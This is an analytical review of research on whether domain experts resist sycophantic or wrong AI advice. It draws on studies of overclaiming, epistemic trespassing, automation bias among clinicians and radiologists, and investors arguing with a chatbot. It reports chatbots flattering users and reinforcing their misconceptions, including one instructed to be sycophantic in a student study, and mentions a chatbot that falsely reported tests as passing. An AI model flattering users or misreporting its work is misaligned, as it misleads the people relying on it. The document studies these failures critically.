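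Chatbot praise might have the same effect as the easy quiz. A consultant whose chatbot praises her grasp of hospital purchasing every day may feel more expert without having learned anything, and then find the chatbot's invented purchasing terms familiar. This is an inference, since nobody in these experiments received praise, but weeks of compliments are a stronger treatment than a ten-minute quiz.

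Fradera's headline is misleading in one respect, because the people who overclaimed were those who considered themselves knowledgeable. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, later separated perceived knowledge from actual knowledge. They combined 17 of their own studies and found that the more people actually knew about a topic, the less they overclaimed. Comparisons of experts and novices in medicine and developmental psychology showed the same pattern, as did an experiment that varied people's expertise. The protection was modest, but it was strongest among people who felt expert, who were also the most likely to overclaim.

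This is some of the clearest evidence that expertise does help. It also suggests that people with high confidence and little knowledge are in the worst position, which describes many professionals one step outside their field. Thinking harder may not help them. Atir and colleagues found that knowledgeable people recognised real terms more or less automatically, while less knowledgeable people deliberated more and may have reasoned their way into false familiarity, which a long conversation gives a user plenty of time to do.

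### Passing judgment outside one's field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, and later asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested the treatments and found they did not work as he claimed, he accused them of fraud and careless science. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses him as the main example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks competence.

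Pauling crossed an obvious boundary, but Ballantyne thinks most trespassing is harder to see because many questions belong to several fields at once. An expert in one of those fields can lack another field's evidence, the skills to interpret it, or both. For example, whether a scheduling tool will sell depends on software, hospital staffing and purchasing rules. A chatbot can give a software consultant pages of apparent evidence about purchasing, but it can't give them the skill to interpret it.

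Ballantyne doubts the common reply from trespassers that good thinking is the same everywhere, because skills transfer poorly between unlike settings. In a 1991 study, historians and schoolchildren read conflicting documents about the first battle of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history judged them best, but historians of other places and periods still did better than the schoolchildren. Training therefore helped with a neighbouring topic, but less than it did in the historians' own specialty. Ballantyne concludes that people should not trust their judgment in a new field until they have a record of being right there.

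Levy and Varley are less strict in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know whom to defer to, and how. That is difficult for someone whose only guide to the new field is the chatbot. Ballantyne accepts that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, but suggests that they should never do it alone, because a colleague from the other field can test and criticise their answers.

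A chatbot's training text covers almost every field, which would help it in this role, but a chatbot that approves of every answer removes the criticism that made the arrangement worthwhile. Ballantyne also leaves open how an outsider could tell whether a colleague fairly represents the other field, and this is even harder to judge with a system that adapts its answers to the person asking.

The argument explains how a skilled person can go wrong without being gullible, but it can't show how often this happens. Pauling's case is famous because his error was spectacular, and Ballantyne did not count the scientists who changed fields and did well.

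### Money already spent

A professional who has paid for a failing project may keep investing in it because of what they have already put in, a tendency called escalation of commitment. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students played an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Students who had made the first funding decision themselves, and then learned that it had turned out badly, gave the most money to the same part the second time. The usual explanation is self-justification, since stopping would mean admitting that the earlier money was wasted.

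The experiment has not replicated cleanly. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt from 2021 that failed and one from 2022 with mixed results. The 2021 researchers reported that escalation was independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection. This does little to show that clever people are equally prone to escalation, because if the basic effect did not appear, there was little for cleverness to reduce. Escalation may well be real outside the laboratory, where people stake their own savings and reputations, but Staw's result alone is weak support for it.

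It is also easy to see escalation where there is none. Let p be the chance that a project succeeds, V what it would then earn, and c the cost of finishing it. Continuing makes financial sense if

pV > c.

Money already spent does not appear in the formula. Suppose a consultant has spent €60,000 on an app, needs another €30,000 to finish it and would earn €200,000 if it succeeded. At a 10% chance of success, finishing is worth €20,000 on average, so she should stop. If a chatbot persuades her that the chance is 40%, finishing seems to be worth €80,000, and she continues without considering the first €60,000.

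We therefore can't tell from a large loss like Biesma's €100,000 which process led to it. The two can also combine, because someone who dreads having wasted €60,000 has a motive to believe in the 40%. A colleague can ease that dread by saying that the first decision was reasonable at the time, but a flattering chatbot offers the more comfortable reassurance that there was no mistake.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

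Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied people, such as firefighters, who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when each of them was right. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them, which requires practice with prompt and accurate feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus among researchers that this kind of skill develops only under specifiable conditions.

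An experienced nurse who feels that a baby is seriously ill meets both conditions, because infections have early signs and the nurse has seen the outcomes of many such cases. A trader who feels that a share will rise usually does not meet them, because the price already reflects any public information that could have predicted the rise. Highly educated specialists who made long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein add that people cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill, and that high confidence is a poor sign of accuracy.

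The conditions apply to each judgment separately, so one person can meet them for one part of a project and fail them for another:

| Judgment | Are there reliable cues? | When does an independent result arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a piece of code will run | Yes | Within seconds |
| Whether an infant has an infection | Yes | Within hours or days |
| Whether a new product will sell | Some | After months or years |
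| Whether a grand theory of physics is right | Few | After years, if anyone tests it |

A founder who launches a product every two years has five results after a decade. Even a poor judge of products, whose launches succeed 30% of the time, has about a 16% chance of succeeding at least three times in five. The chance of that person succeeding at least 30 times in 50 is less than one in 10,000. Five results are too few to reliably distinguish skill from luck, and by the time the fifth arrives, the market may have changed since the first.

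A chatbot can fill this gap between launches by giving the founder thirty favourable reactions in an evening. Because they arrive promptly, they feel like the feedback a programmer learns from. But Kahneman and Klein also require feedback to be accurate, and these reactions are not.

Feedback can also mislead when the judgment itself produces it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he was spreading the disease. Every new case seemed to prove his skill. A user whose excitement draws excited replies from a chatbot is in much the same position, and a longer record of agreement makes the problem worse.

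These conditions concern intuition, so a professional who knows not to trust intuition on a question can still do a calculation, run a trial or ask customers. But it is hard to notice when this is needed, and years of reliable intuition about code or contracts may make it harder.

### Discoveries that come with a check

In 2026, people have made many real discoveries in conversations with AI systems, including some that would have sounded like delusions in 2025. These discoveries include mathematical proofs that a formal proof checker could verify, and solutions to old letters in cipher that could be checked against the letters' own text.

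These projects differ from Brooks's or Millar's in that success did not depend on anyone's opinion, including the AI's. Consider a simple cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and a standard formula from information theory estimates how many letters of English a solver needs before only one key is likely to produce readable text:

log₂(26!) / 3.2 ≈ 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

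The 88 is the key's size in bits, and 3.2 is roughly how many bits per letter are predictable from the regularities of English. Historical ciphers are often more complicated and need more text. But if one fixed key turns a whole message into sensible prose, the solution is almost certainly right, whatever the solver's training and however much the chatbot praised it. The key must be fixed because a solver who may change the rules from line to line can get almost any message from almost any text.

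A proof checker is even stricter, but it does not check that the formal statement means what the user thinks it means. A chatbot could therefore write a valid proof of something trivial and present it as a theory of the universe. Someone has to read the statement, and a mathematician's expertise remains useful for that. The user also has to run the checker themselves, since Brooks's chatbot reported that tests had succeeded when they had not.

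Such discoveries weaken a defence that required no expertise. In 2025, a friend could dismiss the news that a recruiter and a chatbot had overturned mathematics because such things did not happen. Gemini may have rejected Brooks's summary partly for the same reason. Now that AI systems do solve famous problems, a claimed breakthrough is no longer absurd on its face and resembles the plausible theories in Imhoff and Bertlich's research, where reflective people had no advantage.

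Much more then depends on the outside check, as a hypothetical example shows. Every sound claim passes a certain test, and so does one in 100,000 worthless claims. If one such claim in a million is sound, a claim that passes has only about a 9% chance of being right. If one in a thousand is sound, the chance is about 99%. Praise from a chatbot that endorses everything leaves the chance at one in a thousand, which is far too low to justify resigning from a job but high enough that the claim no longer seems absurd.

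Business plans have no proof checker, and the nearest equivalent, asking strangers for money, is less exact. If a founder asks 50 randomly chosen potential customers for a deposit and all of them refuse, the share who would pay is probably below 6%, because a true share of 6% would produce 50 refusals in a row less than 5% of the time. This doesn't prove that a better or cheaper version would fail too. But the chatbot had no part in producing the result, which stays useful as long as the founder doesn't ask the chatbot to explain the refusals away.

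## Experiments comparing experts and non-experts who use AI advice

Doctors resisted wrong AI diagnoses much better than lay people did in one of the few experiments to compare the two. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with a model that diagnosed skin conditions. In some versions, a language model explained the diagnosis in fluent prose. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, reports that these explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI's diagnosis was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong.

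Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. Medical students deferred to wrong diagnoses more than experienced doctors did, so practice seems to have helped doctors resist them in a way that study alone had not. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that reliable judgment comes from repeated cases with feedback.

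It was reasonable for lay people to listen to the AI. If both percentages are changes in the share of correct diagnoses, following the explanations improves their accuracy on average whenever the AI is right in more than 21 / (13 + 21), or about 62%, of cases. But a lay person can't tell in which cases the AI is right.

The doctors who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment were noticeably more likely to defer to it.

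### Investors who felt expert

Unlike skin diagnoses, many business decisions have more than one defensible answer. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 American investors rank three real but anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. The investors then discussed the ranking with a chatbot for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings in advance, and it argued for that ranking as its own judgment.

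They measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company moved. Swapping the top two companies gives a distance of 2, and reversing the whole order gives 4. Movement towards the AI's ranking is the starting distance from it minus the final distance.

| Outcome | Higher self-rated expertise (88 people) | Lower (152 people) | Clear after correction for multiple tests? |
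|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.96 | 1.40 | No |
| Changed their ranking | 38.6% | 52.0% | No |
| Gain in confidence, on a 100-point scale | 4.0 | 8.8 | Yes |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.29 | 5.14 | Yes |
| Moral trust in the AI (0 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.75 | Yes |

People with more investment experience changed their rankings less, felt less influenced and gained less confidence. This is tentative evidence in favour of expertise. The comparison was exploratory, in an experiment designed to study personalised advice, and the difference in how much people changed their rankings could be due to chance. Participants rated their own experience, and only nine called themselves experts. There was also no correct ranking, so smaller changes do not show better judgment.

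Oddly, the more experienced investors placed more moral trust in the AI, meaning they regarded it as more ethical and sincere, although the researchers had chosen its opinion before the conversation began. Someone can think an adviser is sincere and still disagree. With a sycophantic chatbot, however, believing it is sincere is the more dangerous mistake, because it makes praise look like an honest assessment.

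Rahman and colleagues also found that tailoring the arguments to a person's job, age, income and values raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. The tailoring did not detectably change how correct or trustworthy people thought the AI was. They found no reliable sign that expertise altered the effect of tailoring. A chatbot that remembers weeks of conversation with a consultant has plenty of information it could use to tailor its arguments.

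### Good advice refused

Resisting wrong advice is useful only if people still accept good advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. The AI's advice was always correct, but participants didn't learn this during the experiment.

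When the AI advised on every decision, people who rated their financial skill highly accepted 38.2% of its recommendations in the last two tasks, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. Some refusals were harmless because the participant had already chosen one of two good options and the AI recommended the other. But when the self-perceived experts' first answer was wrong, they accepted the advice 56.7% of the time early in the experiment and 41.4% later. That decline could be chance, but they rejected more than four in ten useful corrections even in the early tasks.

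Other participants used an AI that sometimes abstained from giving advice. In the last two tasks, those who considered themselves experts accepted 53.3% of its recommendations, and the rest accepted 68.1%. Self-perceived experts who had used the abstaining AI also reported less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that comparing every recommendation with one's own judgment is tiring, and that people confident in their judgment eventually stop doing it.

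Wolczynski and colleagues classified people by how skilled they felt, so their experiment is better evidence about domain confidence than about domain expertise. In earlier research they cite, professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. They also cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while wrong advice misled novices more easily.

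A related experiment suggests that inflated self-assessment is one reason. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-knowledge, describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence used too little of the AI's advice. The same trait might also make people claim familiarity with invented financial terms, as those who felt expert did in research by Atir and colleagues.

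### Students with a sycophantic assistant

None of these experiments were designed to test flattery. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, although its participants were all novices. Twenty-four undergraduates tried to repair two faulty machine-learning models, using a different chatbot for each. They first wrote down what they thought was wrong. One chatbot was instructed to support their beliefs, while the other had no such instructions and tended to correct their misconceptions.

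With the corrective chatbot, the students closed an average of 49.3% of the gap between the faulty model's performance and that of a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 4.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They asked both chatbots about the same number of questions containing misconceptions and relied on both about equally often. The main difference was that the sycophantic chatbot led them further in directions they had already chosen.

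One student asked the chatbot a mistaken question, received code that addressed the wrong problem, and spent several exchanges trying to make it run. The student later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". An expert would probably have rejected the code immediately, but this experiment cannot confirm that.

The size of the gap is uncertain. A hidden second model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. An ordinary chatbot would not have this information, so it would probably correct people less reliably than the better chatbot did here. The sample was also small, and results varied widely between students.

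Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice that one chatbot was more sycophantic. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict who noticed, but all the students were novices whose knowledge differed only slightly. Some students who got worse help blamed their own questions.

Experience with chatbots, by contrast, appeared to reduce the effect of sycophancy. Students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the task from −100 to 100, and Bo and colleagues scored them higher for confidence in correct beliefs and lower for confidence in wrong ones. The fitted model implies that sycophancy lowered this score by about 22 points among lighter users of AI and by about 4 among heavier users. Heavier users were no better at noticing the sycophancy, but they may have discounted the replies out of habit, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest frequent users do.

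Neither chatbot clearly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already right. The corrective chatbot improved their wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one left those in place. If experts hold fewer wrong beliefs about their field, they should miss fewer corrections when they use a sycophantic chatbot there. But where they are wrong, they would miss the same chance of correction as the students did.

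### Professionals who followed wrong output

Not every experiment with clinicians has shown the steady accuracy of Xu's physicians. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, affects trained people in their own field.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) reports a pilot experiment with clinicians, most of them nurses. The clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the right ones. If an AI were right 80% of the time, clinicians who behaved this way would accept about 67 correct and 10 wrong recommendations in every 100, so 13% of what they accepted would be wrong, compared with 20% of what they received.

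Training in AI did not prevent automation bias in a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports that all of them had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

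Doctors with the error-free version scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% and 76.1% for those with the flawed version. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average loss. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it.

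The Pakistani result and Xu's are compatible because diagnosing a written case requires weighing many findings, while a physician can form an impression of a skin lesion at once. Reading the recommendation before reaching a view also increased deference in Xu's experiment, and the doctors in Pakistan may have done this. Neither explanation has been tested across the two studies.

An older experiment shows that experience can help without being enough. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

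| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

All three groups were about equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. Because the AI was simulated and had a high error rate, these numbers are a poor guide to hospital practice, though experience clearly helped.

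*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who relied on it did worse than those who worked without it, and less skilled consultants were more likely to make this mistake. AI systems have improved greatly since then and may now be able to do that task, but it is still difficult to know when to distrust them.

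In everyday practice, professionals may be less deferential than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' information for their doctors. The researchers found no systematic difference between notes written with and without this help, which is some evidence that doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot. But the notes could also have been similar because the chatbot's assessments were mostly sound. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how often doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

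### Losing track of one's own performance

An expert who accepts a wrong answer could still limit the damage by knowing how uncertain it is. Koch describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, that tested this self-knowledge with logic problems from a law school admission test. In the first, people with AI help scored about three points above the usual level for the test but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

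The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most when working without AI, but this pattern flattened or disappeared when people used it. Strong reasoners therefore seem to have lost some of their usual advantage in judging their own performance. Koch's explanation is that people judge themselves partly by the quality of the finished work, and AI can make anyone's work look competent. The experiments used general reasoning problems, so they do not show how AI affects specialists' ability to judge their performance in their own field.

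One study suggests that working professionals can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took longer when they used early-2025 AI tools but thought the tools had made them faster. The speed result is now dated, but the mistaken estimate is more informative because the programmers knew the work well and had just done it.

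Confidence in their own abilities can also make people more careful. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported putting more effort into evaluating and steering its output. These are self-reports, so people may have described themselves as more critical than they were. Still, a consultant whose knowledge of the field prompts them to check the answer is better protected than one who assumes they would have noticed a mistake.

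### Resisting advice and resisting agreement

In experiments, people who feel expert often reject AI advice, yet the case reports include professionals who accepted months of validation. Most of the experiments measure how people respond to an AI's own opinion, whereas a sycophantic chatbot usually returns the user's opinion with praise and supporting arguments. Someone who is good at resisting an AI's opinion can still be poor at resisting support for their own.

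The usual measure of advice-taking shows the gap clearly. Researchers calculate the weight a person gives to advice as

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a consultant expects 100 hospitals to buy her scheduling tool, an AI predicts 20, and she revises her forecast to 80. Then w = (80 − 100) / (20 − 100) = 0.25, so she has moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's prediction. If the AI instead agrees with her forecast of 100 and she keeps it, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so w is undefined. She may have become much more certain of her forecast, but w does not measure that change.

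In the last two tasks of Wolczynski's experiment, the AI always recommended something other than the participant's first choice, so the low acceptance among those who felt expert is entirely a reaction to disagreement. Rahman and colleagues had to exclude the 35 investors who already agreed with the AI from a similar calculation.

An experiment that offers only contrary advice cannot detect differences in how people respond to agreement. Suppose two consultants are each 80% sure of a project, or odds of 4 to 1. Both are sceptical of contrary advice, so one contrary reply only divides their odds by 1.1, leaving them about 78% sure. The first is equally unmoved by agreement, so each agreeing reply multiplies her odds by 1.1. The second treats agreement as a sign that the chatbot understands the subject, so each agreeing reply multiplies his odds by 1.5. After ten agreeing replies, she is 91%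 sure and he is 99.6% sure.

The typical expert may resemble the second consultant, although this is an inference. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people trusted and accepted advice more readily when it matched their prior beliefs. The radiologists who ignored correct AI advice did so especially when it contradicted them. Wolczynski and colleagues think confident users avoid advice because reconciling two opinions is tiring, and advice that agrees with them spares them that work.

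In Rahman's experiment, however, the more experienced investors gained only about half as much confidence as the others. If they were also sceptical of AI advice that agreed with them, that scepticism would protect them from flattery. Across the whole sample, people whose first ranking was closer to the AI's gained more confidence, but Rahman and colleagues do not report whether this differed by expertise. If the 35 people who fully agreed with the AI were divided like the rest of the sample, only about 13 of them had higher expertise, too few to show whether it did.

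Forming a judgment before seeing an AI's answer is a common defence against wrong advice, and Xu's physicians deferred less when they did so. With a sycophantic chatbot, however, this defence may backfire, because an expert who states her opinion in the prompt tells the chatbot what to validate. Bo and colleagues asked students to form their own hypotheses first because their pilot studies had shown that open-ended questions gave the sycophantic chatbot little to agree with. A consultant could keep the benefit of forming her own view by writing down her forecast privately and asking the chatbot what would make such a product fail.

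An is more hopeful about expertise. Based on informal observation of roughly 10 to 20 colleagues, he hypothesizes that experts detect and correct sycophancy, so a chatbot's deference lets them steer it towards better work, while novices steer it towards their own mistakes. This is plausible for code that an expert can inspect and run, but it assumes that the expert's feedback is right, which is less certain for a new product in an unfamiliar market.

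No published experiment appears to have tested whether experts resist unearned agreement better than novices do. Researchers could give both groups problems from the experts' field that are hard enough for experts to get some wrong, record their first answers, and have the chatbot endorse or dispute each answer at random. The main measure would be how much each group's confidence rose after the chatbot endorsed a wrong answer.

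### What the experiments leave out

The experiment with a deliberately sycophantic chatbot had no experts, and the experiments with working professionals did not have a chatbot that echoed their views:

| Experiment | Participants | How the AI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Physicians and lay people | Gave its own diagnosis, right or wrong |
| Rahman and colleagues | Investors who rated their own experience | Argued for a ranking chosen in advance |
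| Wolczynski and colleagues | Members of the public who rated their own financial skill | Gave correct advice or sometimes none |
| Bo and colleagues | Undergraduate novices | Supported or corrected the student's beliefs |
| Trial in Pakistan | Physicians trained in AI use | Gave recommendations with or without planted errors |

As in the experiments on flattering advice, participants worked on tasks set by the researchers and had little to lose by changing their minds. Rahman's investors did not know which companies they were ranking and did not have to invest any money in their choices. Having real money at stake could make professionals check more carefully, or make an unfavourable answer harder to accept.

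Participants spent little time with the AI, at most ten minutes for Rahman's investors and 75 minutes for the doctors in Pakistan. The declining acceptance among Wolczynski's self-perceived experts suggests that behaviour can change even in that time. Over several weeks, a professional might grow tired of a chatbot's opinions and stop reading them. But Koch also cites an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed raised after the AI was gone. If repeated praise has a similar effect, it could leave a professional more certain of a plan than the evidence warrants, even if they accepted none of the chatbot's advice.
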